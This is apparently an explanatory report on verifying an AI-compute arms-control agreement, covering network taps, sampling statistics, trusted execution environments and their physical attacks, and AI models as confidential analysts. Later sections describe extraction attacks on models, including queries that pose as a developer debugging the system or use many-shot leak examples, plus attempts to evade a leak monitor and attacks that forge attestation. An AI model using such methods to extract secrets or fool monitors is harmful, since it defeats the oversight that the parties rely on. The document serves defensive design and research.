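| Tamper-evident enclosure | Whether someone opened a device | Skilled tampering may leave no trace | Very little |

### Committing first and choosing later

Readings also have to reach the secure server unaltered. A sensor can sign each reading with a secret key stored inside it, as the IAEA's cameras do, so that any later change can be detected. If each signature also covers a digital fingerprint of all the earlier readings, any gap in the series can be detected too. However, a signature can't show that the sensor measured the right thing, since a meter on the wrong cable would still produce valid signatures.

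In Cankaya's design, the inspecting party receives fingerprints while the host keeps the data:

1. An optical splitter on the cable copies the traffic to the tap.
2. The tap turns groups of data packets into fingerprints, signs them and sends them to both sides. These are the host's commitments. The host calculates the same fingerprints from its own copy, to check that the tap is sending nothing else.
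3. The host stores the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what the data behind each series of fingerprints represent. The manifest is only a claim for later testing.
4. The inspecting party picks a random sample of fingerprints and challenges the host to produce the data behind them.
5. The host puts those data into a closed computing environment on the site. Computers there compare them with the fingerprints and the manifest, rerun the calculation and check whether it obeyed the rules. Only the agreed result leaves.

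As in the warhead tests, the host has to commit before it knows what the inspecting party will choose. Each side records when each fingerprint arrives, rather than having the tap send the time, because the last digits of a sent time could carry a hidden message.

If the host can't produce data that match a fingerprint, it fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result, the manifest may be false or the equipment may have failed, so the parties have to investigate. The inspecting party can also reanalyze old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool methods that nobody has invented yet. This advantage disappears if the host deletes its raw data every week.

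Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya presents the design as a draft for others to criticise, and says the redundant hardware in the taps still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it.

### Submitted data and direct queries

Designs differ in how much they let the host supply. The easiest option is to accept the readings that AI chips already produce about their own power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on more than 1,400 records of such readings, covering over 100 hours. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, it averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty families of disguise but detected only about 43% of training under the hardest one.

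Gargiulo and Kulp also raise a more basic objection, which is that the host's own software collects these readings, so the host could invent them or replay old ones. A better classifier would not solve this problem. They prefer a probe that belongs to the inspecting party, which requires physical access to the chips and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Many hosts would resist this.

A system could also test the machines directly with the *memory challenges* Cankaya describes, in which a device requests randomly chosen pieces of data that a server should be holding and times the reply. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. If the inspecting party first fills all the spare memory with random data, correct and prompt replies suggest that the memory has no room for anything else. Early experiments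 on filling memory are under way, but Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Direct questions make it harder for a host to choose which evidence to show, but they require a channel into the hall that could also be used for sabotage. Baker and colleagues would keep sensors off the internet, partly to make it hard for the inspecting party to message many of them at once.

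Fingerprints are a reasonable compromise. The host submits the data, but it must match fingerprints that the inspecting party's taps have already recorded. This works only for information that crosses a tap, so the host could still write a false project description to fit whatever the taps had recorded. For such documents, the AI analyst would need to be able to request more records, and to report "cannot tell" if the host refused.

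### How many records to check

Let *f* be the fraction of records that contain a violation, and *m* the number of records that the inspecting party checks at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of picking an innocent record, so the chance that all *m* are innocent is (1 − *f*)ᵐ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

If 1% of records are violations, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspecting party would need to check about 3,000 records to restore it to 95%.

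The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so a small sample is enough even in very large facilities. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If random checks of about 11,000 requests found no violations, the inspecting party could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all the requests were violations.

The formula assumes that the AI analyst recognises every violation it checks. If it recognised only half, 300 checks at a violation rate of 1% would have a 78% chance of finding at least one violation, instead of 95%. The formula also assumes that the sample is truly random and that every activity left a record.

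Checking 300 records a week would be ample for the hall's rule if each record represented the same amount of computing. A host that devoted 1% of the hall to hidden training would need about 80 years to reach the limit. Sampling is much less useful against a rare but serious act. If an agreement banned the use of AI to design biological weapons, and one request in a million broke the ban, 300 checks would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding a violation.

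### Accounting for all the computing

Sampling can't find work that left no record, so the inspecting party also has to compare the hall's total activity with the total in the declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest counting *chip-hours*, where one chip-hour is one chip active for an hour. In simplified form,

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation),

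where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the work achieved.

Suppose the hall's meters show 1.56 million chip-hours in a week, and the host declares 9 × 10²³ operations. Each chip can perform at most 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for all the chip-hours. But if the inspecting party believes that efficient code would have achieved 50%, the declared work accounts for only 1.25 million chip-hours, leaving about a fifth unexplained.

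An honest host with inefficient code would produce the same gap as a host hiding something. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, so the estimate matters a lot. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high efficiency, which leaves less room for hidden work, and giving honest hosts technical help to achieve it. In this example, the unexplained fifth would take more than eight years to add up to the limit, so the parties could tolerate the uncertainty for some time if they kept a running total.

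The calculation also depends on the declared work having taken place. The inspecting party can test this by taking two saved states of a program and rerunning the steps between them. This would work for many physics simulations as well as for AI training, though the weapons code would have to enter the closed environment. The host could instead move the weapons simulations to ordinary processors that are poorly suited to AI. That might be its best choice, because it would remove its most sensitive secret from the hall before the sensors arrived.

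Other physical signals can expose a false reading. The heat the cooling system removes should roughly match the electricity the meters record, and both should fit the declared work. If three checks each miss a violation 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they share a weakness, such as relying on the same compromised computer, the figure could be close to 20%.

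### Facilities that nobody declared

None of these measures would reveal a second, undeclared hall. If the inspecting party thought there was a 20% chance that one existed, a year of "consistent" reports from the declared hall should barely change that estimate, because a host that was cheating elsewhere would have every reason to keep the declared hall compliant.

Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden halls by tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction. This is more practical than it might seem because, according to O'Gara and colleagues, advanced data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and a few companies dominated their design and manufacture.

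The sampling formula applies here too. Suppose a register lists 1.5 million chips, roughly the low end of an estimate of NVIDIA's H100 shipments in 2024. If the host had secretly moved 10,000 of them to a second hall, inspectors who asked to see 300 randomly chosen chips would have an 87% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Asking to see about 450 would raise the chance to 95%. Inspectors would need a reliable way to identify each chip, so that the host could not show them a substitute.

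The most obvious gap in the register is chips sold before the agreement, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them. A state that makes its own chips could also leave some off the register, so monitoring would have to begin at the factory. Some designs would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a new licence, which would make a diverted chip much less useful. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's computers, so several parties would probably have to approve each refusal to issue one.

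Hidden facilities will also become harder to find as chips improve and training methods become more efficient, because a smaller facility will be able to do the same forbidden work. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They see its main use as overseeing the most advanced AI systems while others prepare defences against what those systems can do.

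## A server that both sides can trust

Even if the readings are genuine and complete, they go to a computer in the host's building that both sides have reason to distrust. The host fears that some part of it sends out secrets, while the inspecting party fears that it runs a different program from the one agreed, such as one that prints "consistent" every week regardless of the readings. Either side could have tampered with the machine before installation, and the host has physical access to it for years afterwards.

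Cloud computing has a milder version of this problem. A hospital may rent computers from a company that should not see its patients' records. The industry addresses this with trusted execution environments, and most designs for the secure server start from them.

### Checking a program from a distance

The processor in such a machine encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. The operating system, which normally controls everything on a computer, can still start or stop the program, but it should not be able to read or alter the program's data.

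A large AI model also needs AI chips, so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's chips can start in a protected mode. The hardware then encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chips, and an AI chip releases the session keys only after attestation succeeds. On one recent system, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the operator still launches the protected program, assigns AI chips to it and manages the switches that connect them. A host could therefore halt the analysis, even if it could not change the result.

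The inspecting party also has to find out, from another country, which program is inside. Attestation does this in four steps:

1. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the program as it loads.
2. The inspecting party sends a random number, *r*, that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number together with a secret key held in the hardware: σ = Sign(Hash(program), *r*).
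4. The inspecting party uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine processor. It then checks that the fingerprint matches its own copy of the agreed program and that the number is *r*.

The random number prevents *replay*. Without it, the host could save a valid attestation on Monday, load a different program on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's signature. A saved signature fails the check because it contains an old number. But the number also carries information into the site, and a compromised program could treat a particular value as an instruction. The two sides could avoid this by generating the number jointly.

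An attestation of the program alone does not show which data it used. Duddu and He therefore also have the hardware sign fingerprints of the model, its instructions, its inputs and its answer. For the computing hall, the inspecting party could compare the input fingerprints with the commitments it already held from the sensors. In Duddu and He's tests, fingerprinting the model took about a minute and was needed only once. The signatures added less than 0.2% to the running time.

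### What the signature takes for granted

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that users must still trust AMD (including the low-level software inside its chips) and the cryptography. They must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. The primer adds that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct, so it would not reveal a flaw in the agreed program.

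In a cloud data centre, one company usually houses the hardware and runs the software that controls it. Customers distrust that software but assume that the company won't take its own machines apart. That assumption is reasonable for a business with a reputation to lose, but not for a state that wants to hide a treaty violation in its own building. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of AI models, makes a similar assumption and leaves physical attacks, such as swapping the AI chips, out of scope.

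The chip maker is also a problem, because anyone who controlled its signing keys could make a fake processor look genuine. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese inspector of an American facility would have to believe that the US government could not obtain those keys. A Chinese host would have to believe that nobody had built a hidden channel into the chips to send data out.

Examining the chips would not be enough to show that the server can be trusted. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds no known way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. This weakens the lottery proposed for warhead detectors, in which inspectors use one copy and take the others home to dismantle. Inspectors could strip the spare chips layer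 by layer under a microscope, but Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even this would reveal the whole design.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, two academic teams showed that the assumption about physical access matters in practice. Each put a small device inside a server and used it to obtain secrets that the processor was supposed to protect. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose attestation keys. The Battering RAM device cost $50 to build, according to SecurityWeek.

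The WireTap team extended its work to newer machines in October 2025, under the name TEE.fail. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) relayed a report that this attack defeated the latest protections from all three chip makers. The attacker needs to get inside the machine and control its operating system, which a host would normally be able to do. The attack takes three minutes according to that report, and about fifteen according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about protected machines run by untrusted operators.

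The forum post also reports that the researchers forged an attestation with a nonsensical program fingerprint, and that it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A host with this ability could sign a clean report every week, with the right random number and the fingerprint of the agreed program, without ever running the AI analyst.

The manufacturers have not promised a remedy. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such physical attacks fall outside what its technology is meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and said AMD planned no mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware. Some newer Intel processors have a setting that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

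*TEE Anchor* also points out that these attacks are harder to carry out at tightly guarded sites, such as cloud data centres. At the host's own site, however, the guards work for the host, which has the most to gain from an attack.

Neutral guards would not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD server processors. The parties would have to choose hardware without known flaws of this kind and be ready to replace it when someone found one.

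These attacks threaten the two sides differently. The host already knows its own secrets, so breaking into the server would mainly let it forge reports or read any private tests the inspecting party loaded. The host's secrets are at risk if the inspecting party gets hold of the machine, for instance by taking it away to check for tampering. Encryption inside the processor therefore offers less protection for an on-site server than for a cloud customer, and the parties need other ways to protect both the reports and the secrets.

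### Guarding the machine together

The most direct remedy is a room that neither side can enter alone. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a data centre that both sides help to build, inspect and guard. Nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Inspectors would be there often at first and would later return for repairs, random checks and challenge inspections. Cameras, microphones and motion sensors could show whether anyone had touched the equipment, but not what it was calculating.

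The choice of instruments needs care, because even a guard's power meter could be used for spying. Harack and colleagues note that detailed power readings, taken 1,000 times a second, can leak data from an AI chip even when it runs in a protected mode.

The machine could also answer a fresh cryptographic challenge every few seconds. A missed answer would show when somebody might have opened the case, which would help against an attack that takes minutes, but it would not prove tampering, because AI chips often fail. The method is useless if the host copied the machine's secret key beforehand, so joint guarding has to begin before either side has been alone with the machine.

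Harack and colleagues favour a neutral country for the most sensitive checks, since a state can always seize a facility on its own territory by force. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every component that holds data, without asking the other. Putting the computing hall in a neutral country would make forged reports less likely, but the host would have to send its weapons code abroad, even if encrypted. Many military hosts would probably prefer a jointly guarded room at home. The inspecting party would then have to accept that the host could storm the room, though not secretly.

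An *air gap* removes every remote connection to the machine. People carry encrypted data in by hand and deliver the keys separately. Creating an air gap is harder than unplugging the network cable, because sound, radio waves and staff can also carry information. The gap also makes joint guarding more difficult, since the guards' cameras must either send signals out or stay inside the gap, where somebody must watch them too. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors working in such a place could signal a verdict with flags visible from far outside. Three flags would be enough for the hall's three possible verdicts.

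Wiping the server's memory after each analysis protects the host. The two sides could check the wipe with the memory challenges that Cankaya describes for finding hidden work, since a server full of random data has little room for old secrets. The running total and the commitments have to survive the wipe. The server could encrypt them with two keys, one from each side, so that neither side could read them alone.

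### Simple exits and duplicate machines

Older chips with larger parts and fewer layers can be inspected, but they are too slow to run a capable AI model. However, the parties do not need to inspect every component if simple hardware controls the output. The AI chips could do the analysis inside a sealed box, while a chip that both sides had checked let only the three permitted words out. A processor as basic as the 6502 in the Apple IIe could do this filtering.

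Harack and colleagues think that such external hardware might be ready with as little as several months of focused work, because the parties could make it with older manufacturing methods. New security features inside AI chips would take several years. But a simple exit mainly protects the host, because it cannot check whether the word passing through it is honest.

Duplicate machines can help the inspecting party. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs each supply a security processor built to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. If the same approach were applied to the whole server, the host and the inspecting party would each supply a machine that ran the agreed model on the same data. The exit would release "consistent" only if both machines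 had produced that result. To forge a clean report, someone would then need to control both machines or the part that compares their outputs.

AI calculations on different types of chip may not match down to the last digit, so the exit should compare the final words. If each machine gave the right word 99% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would disagree without any tampering in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. The exit could report these disagreements as "cannot tell".

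Duplication prevents a false "consistent" or "not consistent", but either side could block the report by deliberately making the two machines disagree. Duplication also does less for secrecy, because a hidden transmitter in either machine could leak the data. If both machines run the same AI model, they share any flaw or hidden loyalty in it. The comparison has to take place somewhere safe, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside several nested enclosures made by different blocs.

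### Two routes to verifiable confidential computing

Harack and colleagues combine many of these measures in what they call *verifiable confidential computing*. Ideally, only the host could see what its computers had done, but it could later prove exactly and completely what they did. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that achieves this, and they propose two ways to approximate it.

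One approach would use the trusted execution environments in recent AI chips to produce commitments to the code, inputs and outputs of the work in the host's data centre. The other would use network equipment and sealed enclosures to produce commitments to the traffic between machines, much as in Cankaya's design for network taps. It would work with older AI chips and would not require trust in their security features, but somebody still has to develop the equipment.

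The two approaches are the same from that point. The inspecting party receives the commitments, and the host keeps the data. The host later sends encrypted data to the jointly guarded data centre in a neutral country. Computers there check the data against the commitments and run the agreed tests, which may include private tests from the inspecting party. Both sides receive the results, and the centre deletes the data. If the host's data centre used both approaches at once, a cheater would have to defeat two systems that are trusted for different reasons.

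This arrangement would change the plan for the hall, because the most demanding analysis would happen abroad. It could also work with a jointly guarded room on the host's site, but the risk of tampering would be greater.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) says that existing hardware can support checks on low-sensitivity computing at a limited scale. For extremely sensitive computing, it calls for serious investment in data-centre security and does not expect industry alone to reach the standard that states require in arms control. Harack and colleagues add that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a determined attack by a state with strong cyber forces. Weapons simulations are extremely sensitive, so today's commercial equipment would not be good enough for the hall.

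### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, would put a small security processor beside an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This "guarantee processor" could produce verifiable reports of what the AI chip had done, or prevent the chip from breaking agreed rules. Such devices could protect the secure server. If installed throughout the hall, they could also replace some of the external sensors.

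Aarne and Petrie argue that states will need hardware designed for this purpose. Commercial chip makers usually plan for weaker attackers than a rival government, and they rush to release products before their competitors. Buyers have little ability to judge a chip's security. Open designs would help, and projects such as OpenTitan already publish security hardware designs for others to examine. But a published design can still contain a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

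They therefore suggest that distrustful states design critical parts together and justify every choice. A designer who wanted to add a hidden weakness would have to explain why that option was better than the alternatives. The enclosure may need this process most, because engineers have no equivalent of a mathematical proof that a box will resist tampering.

A trustworthy design also needs trustworthy manufacturing. Under the plan, representatives of the main blocs would watch the factories, and chips would go to randomly chosen testing centres. Inspectors would test a small sample in great detail, perhaps one device in 1,000. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but a single altered device would escape 99.9% of the time. Devices would also be assigned to buyers at random, so an attacker could not easily send an altered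 one to a chosen site. For protecting one secure server, this is more useful than testing a sample.

The case for flexHEGs is strong if states expect to regulate AI chips for decades, but flexHEGs are a poor basis for an agreement that has to start soon because they are still only a proposal. The international body, the supervised factories and the tamper-resistant enclosure would all have to be in place before they could be used.

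### Cryptography in place of trusted hardware

Cryptographers have other ways to compute on secret data that rely more on mathematics and less on trusting a chip, but their main drawback is that they are slow. By contrast, Duddu and He cite earlier tests in which trusted execution environments added less than 7% to running time, so an hour's analysis would take at most about 64 minutes. The slowdown can be greater for short inputs, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), but the hall's logs would be long.

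If the parties trusted only the main processor's protection, they could do without AI chips. *SpliTEE* (2026) tested two small models and found this about 14 times slower than using an unprotected AI chip. Nearly all of the slowdown came from running without an AI chip, not from the protection. Taking 14 hours instead of one would be tolerable for a weekly report.

*Multi-party computation* splits each secret among several machines. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. One machine receives the random number 52 and the other receives 55, which add up to 107, or 7 after wrapping. Neither number alone reveals anything about the secret. The machines can add two secrets by adding their own shares, but multiplying or comparing secrets requires extra work and messages between the machines, and a language model needs enormous numbers of these operations.

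The usual benchmark is PUMA, a system that shares the work among three parties. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA took about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model. At that speed, if the AI analyst wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before choosing its word, the weekly report would take about five weeks. Newer methods are only modestly faster. For example, *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made a leading two-server system 1.24 to 1.50 times faster on smaller models.

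FuseFSS assumes that the two servers do not share their data with each other and that both follow the rules. Rival states would be unlikely to share data, but either might break the rules, and protecting against that requires further work. The servers also exchange a lot of data as they compute. Duddu and He mention about 60 gigabytes for one earlier system and 285 for another. Sending 60 gigabytes over the restricted cable considered earlier, at one bit a second, would take about 15,000 years. Both servers would therefore have to be on the host's site, where the inspecting party would again need to guard its own.

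*Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to work on data without decrypting them. The host could encrypt its logs and send them to the inspecting party, whose computers would run the model and return an encrypted answer. Neither side would need to trust the other's hardware for the analysis. But only the host could decrypt the answer, so it would have to prove that it had reported the answer honestly. The inspecting party would also keep the encrypted logs, so the encryption would have to remain unbreakable for as long as the secrets mattered.

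This method has advanced quickly in 2026. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the code of Themis, a system that ran all the layers of an eight-billion-parameter model on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed 128 encrypted tokens with a model of that size in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. On BERT, a much smaller and older language model, it took 24.6 seconds, compared with the 602 seconds reported for an earlier system.

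At the eight-chip speed, a million tokens of logs would take a little over two days, which is fast enough for a weekly report. But the model would read separate passages of about a hundred words, so it could not connect a job on page 3 with its continuation on page 300. The times also cover only reading the text, not writing an answer, and the most capable models are far larger. Homomorphic encryption is now fast enough for a simple first sort of the records, but not for the investigation the AI analyst is supposed to carry out.

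With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the host would run the analysis itself and prove that it had done so correctly. Its data would never leave its own computers, and the inspecting party would not need to trust those computers. The proof would have to refer to commitments from the sensors, because otherwise the host could run a correct calculation on invented data. Harack and colleagues considered such proofs potentially ideal but impractical at scale because they require an enormous amount of computation. They also doubted that the method could answer most questions about AI rules.

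| Method | What the parties must assume | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | An honest chip maker and no physical tampering | Less than 7% slower than normal |
| Multi-party computation | Machines that do not collude and, in the fastest designs, follow the rules | About five minutes per token, seven billion parameters |
| Homomorphic encryption | Lasting encryption and an honestly decrypted answer | 25.3 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight chips, eight billion parameters |
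| Zero-knowledge proof | Sound mathematics and genuine input data | Impractical at scale, according to Harack and colleagues |

The parties could also divide the work between two methods. Adding up the hall's declared operations is simple arithmetic, so the host could prove the running total with a zero-knowledge proof, while the AI analyst examines the logs and program code. The total would remain trustworthy even if somebody later broke the server's attestation.

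## An AI model as the trusted intermediary

Adding up the running total is simple arithmetic, but something must first decide which jobs to include. No formula can determine whether a "fluid dynamics" job is really a training run, or whether an engineer on video is replacing a broken fan or installing an unregistered chip. The evidence consists of code, logs, job descriptions and pictures, which have to be interpreted in context.

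Duddu and He give an example of what a language model can add. Two organisations each hold a secret list of suspicious bank accounts and want to know which kinds of fraud appear on both. One list mentions a customer who makes deposits just under $10,000, and the other mentions an account whose deposits are split to stay below a threshold. Conventional methods for comparing secret lists look for identical or nearly identical entries, so they would find no match. A model can recognise that both entries describe the same kind of fraud and report only the kind of fraud.

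A model also accepts instructions in ordinary language, so the diplomats who negotiate a compliance question could write it themselves. But ordinary language is vague. A programmer counting "training runs" would need to ask whether two runs that share a starting point count as one or two. A model will give an answer even if nobody has decided, so the parties need to define their terms in its instructions and test them on worked cases.

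### Three conditions for trusting a model

People who don't trust each other have traditionally relied on a neutral third party or on cryptography. Shumailov and colleagues, at Google and Google DeepMind, argue that a capable AI model can be the neutral party. They call the arrangement a *trusted capable model environment*. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs.

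In the simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much money they have. Each enters a whole number, the model is prompted to pick the larger, and the system can output only "first" or "second". Cryptography already solves this problem, probably more efficiently. The case for using a model is stronger when the task is hard to define. For example, a landlord and a business tenant could let a model review each day's camera recordings and raise an alert only if the tenant had severely damaged the premises.

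Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions:

- *No memory between uses.* The model must not learn from the data or keep any trace of them.
- *Controlled information flow.* The parties fix in advance what may enter and leave, and can verify that the system is using the agreed model, prompt and limits.
- *A trustworthy and capable model.* The model can do the task well enough, and behaves as all the parties expect.

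They say that current technology meets all three requirements only partially. In their idealised version, the model is built into the circuits of a chip, which the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip's memory can be erased on command, and a metal cage blocks radio signals. The AI chips they considered had no guaranteed way to erase their memory, so an operator would have to isolate them and switch the power off and on between jobs.

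In the computing hall, an analyst that starts afresh every week cannot recall that a job looked slightly odd three weeks ago, so a host could hide a violation by spreading it over many weeks, each of which would look only slightly odd. The parties could let the analyst leave notes for its successor, encrypted along with the running total. They would then have to agree on what the notes may contain, because detailed notes would preserve the secrets that the server is supposed to delete.

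Trustworthiness is the hardest condition to establish. Cryptographic methods come with proofs, whereas Shumailov and colleagues describe the guarantees of their approach as "more heuristic and thus weaker". Research could strengthen these guarantees, but part of the weakness is permanent, because proving that a system always computes the right answer requires an exact definition of the right answer, which a question in ordinary language does not provide. The parties could therefore only estimate the AI analyst's soundness and completeness from tests.

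In one such test, Shumailov and colleagues generated a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points and coloured the points in three colours. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check that no two linked points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was right in 83% of cases, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones, so an analyst that performed this way would deny a clean report to most honest hosts.

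The model, now long out of date, was more often able to write a correct program for checking the colouring than to check the colouring itself. This observation is still useful, and an AI analyst should likewise write a short program whenever part of a question has an exact answer and use its own judgement for the rest.

### Training a model not to repeat secrets

A protected server prevents outsiders from reading the model's memory, but it does not stop the model from repeating a secret in its answer. In September 2026, Duddu and He built a working system to deal with this. It has a monitor that checks each answer, a model that rewrites the answers the monitor flags, and a model they specially trained to do the main task.

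They used a method called *latent adversarial training*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it passes from layer to layer. During training, an automated adversary nudges some of those numbers in whatever direction makes a leak most likely, and the training process then adjusts the model to keep the secret anyway. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

*L* = max over δ of [−ln(1 − *p*(δ))] + β × *K*,

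where δ is a nudge of limited size and *p*(δ) is the probability that the model leaks the secret after that nudge. If *p* is 0.9, the first term is 2.3, and if *p* is 0.01, it is only about 0.01. *K* measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour, and β sets how much that matters. Without *K*, the model could learn to keep secrets by becoming useless.

Duddu and He tested three models with downloadable parameters, each from a different developer. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to share a single AI chip with the monitor. There were three tasks:

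- *Questions about a private document.* One party supplies a text and others ask about it. In one example, a reader may learn in which century the Vikings conquered the English kingdoms, but not certain place names.
- *Comparing private sets.* Each party supplies several short texts, and the model names only the categories that they have in common.
- *Searching a private database.* The model answers questions from a collection of passages without revealing which passage it used.

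The attackers knew which details were secret and designed their queries to extract them. Some queries posed as requests from a developer who was debugging the system. Others began with dozens of examples in which a model gave secrets away. Across the three models, the share of answers that repeated a secret word for word was as follows:

| Task | Unprotected | After training | With monitor as well | General accuracy lost |
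|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 57–100% | 11–18% | about 1% | 0.6–5.3 points |
| Comparing sets | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% | 2.1–4.7 points |
| Searching a database | 79–100% | 3–23% | 0–3% | 2.4–4.5 points |

The last column gives the loss in percentage points on two standard multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The models mostly stayed almost as good at the tasks themselves, but one became noticeably worse at comparing sets.

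Much of the protection comes from the monitor. Training alone sometimes made leaks more likely when the attacker asked the model to describe or spell out a secret instead of stating it. On the database task, one model leaked secrets this way 61% of the time before training and 89% after. Adding the monitor cut this to 5%. In a test of its accuracy, the monitor caught 75% to 98% of leaks, depending on the task and model. Duddu and He also tried queries designed to evade the monitor, and report that these failed against the trained models.

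Paraphrased leaks are harder to count than exact ones. Duddu and He used copies of the same model as the monitor and as the judge that checked for paraphrased leaks, so the judge might also have missed paraphrases subtle enough to get past the monitor. The figures in the table don't have this problem because they come from simple text matching.

If each of 40 hostile queries had an independent 1% chance of extracting a secret, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 33%. That risk might be tolerable if the secret were a telephone number, but not if it were the dimensions of a warhead.

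The secrets in these tests were names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers that a standard program had found in public texts. The tests did not count leaks of anything the program had missed, so Duddu and He call their figures a lower bound. A weapons laboratory's secrets could include the spacing of a simulation grid or the order in which jobs run, and a list of forbidden words would not cover these. The attackers used published techniques rather than the resources of a state, and the tests excluded physical attacks on the hardware.

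The tests also leave out the main danger in the computing hall, which is that a cheating host would try to deceive the model into giving a clean report. The attackers in the tests were trying to extract secrets, and a filter that passes only three words already prevents the analyst from quoting anything. The training would be more useful if the parties wanted a written explanation, for instance of why the answer was "cannot tell".

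In the database task, an outsider who could see which records the computer opened might work out what the question was about, so Duddu and He made the model read every record in a fixed order. This cut an observer's chance of guessing a relevant record from 63% to 5%. The same method could also be used in the hall, where the observer would be the host, who already knows what the records say but would like to know which ones the analyst finds suspicious. Reading everything takes two or three seconds per record, and Duddu and He consider it impractical for more than about 100,000 records.

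### A plan that both sides sign

The auditor-in-a-box prototype of 2026 focuses on how the parties agree on what the model will do. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the procedure for an AI company that wants to check its customers' conversations for dangerous uses. Customers may fear that the company will also look for other things, such as their political opinions, so the company and the customer sign a joint *plan*. A model with downloadable parameters then carries out the plan on a protected server. Both parties must sign again to change its scope.

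The plan is a chain of small steps, each either ordinary program code or an instruction to a named model. In one example, a model compares the company's search request with the published monitoring policy. If the request is within the policy, a model applies the request to the conversations. Ordinary code then looks for personal details and blocks results about groups that are too small, and a final check decides whether the company may see the result. Because the final check can be ordinary code, the one-bit limit holds whatever the model does.

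The company stores the conversations encrypted, and only the protected server can decrypt them, under a plan both sides have signed. The same arrangement could preserve the hall's old logs for a later dispute without letting the inspecting party read them. But the logs would still exist, and bad security could expose them.

The prototype works from start to finish on real protected hardware, but it is still a demonstration. A signed plan can prove that the system put the agreed question to the data it received, but even with better hardware it could not prove that the company isn't doing something forbidden with other data on a machine the plan does not mention.

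The prototype's designers would deal with this by sending in an independent evaluator with broad access to the company's systems. The evaluator would decide which questions to ask and turn each one into an automatic check that might release one bit a week, then return periodically to make sure the checks were still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. Some AI companies might accept this, and Anthropic has already let in a tester from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A military host would probably refuse, since avoiding such visits is much of the reason for having the server. Verification of the hall would then have to rely on power meters, network taps and chip tracking.

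### Trials between real organisations

Agreeing on a plan can take much longer than running it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, timed the whole process in a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The aim was to let the institute test a company's secret AI model with secret questions, but the trial used public stand-ins: GPT-2, an old and very small language model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

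Each organisation first published a fake version of its asset in the same format as the real one. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program and submitted it with rules about the inputs, the outputs and the conditions for running it. Both organisations read the code and signed it. A protected server in Microsoft's cloud then received the two real assets, ran the program, sent the researcher the results and shut down.

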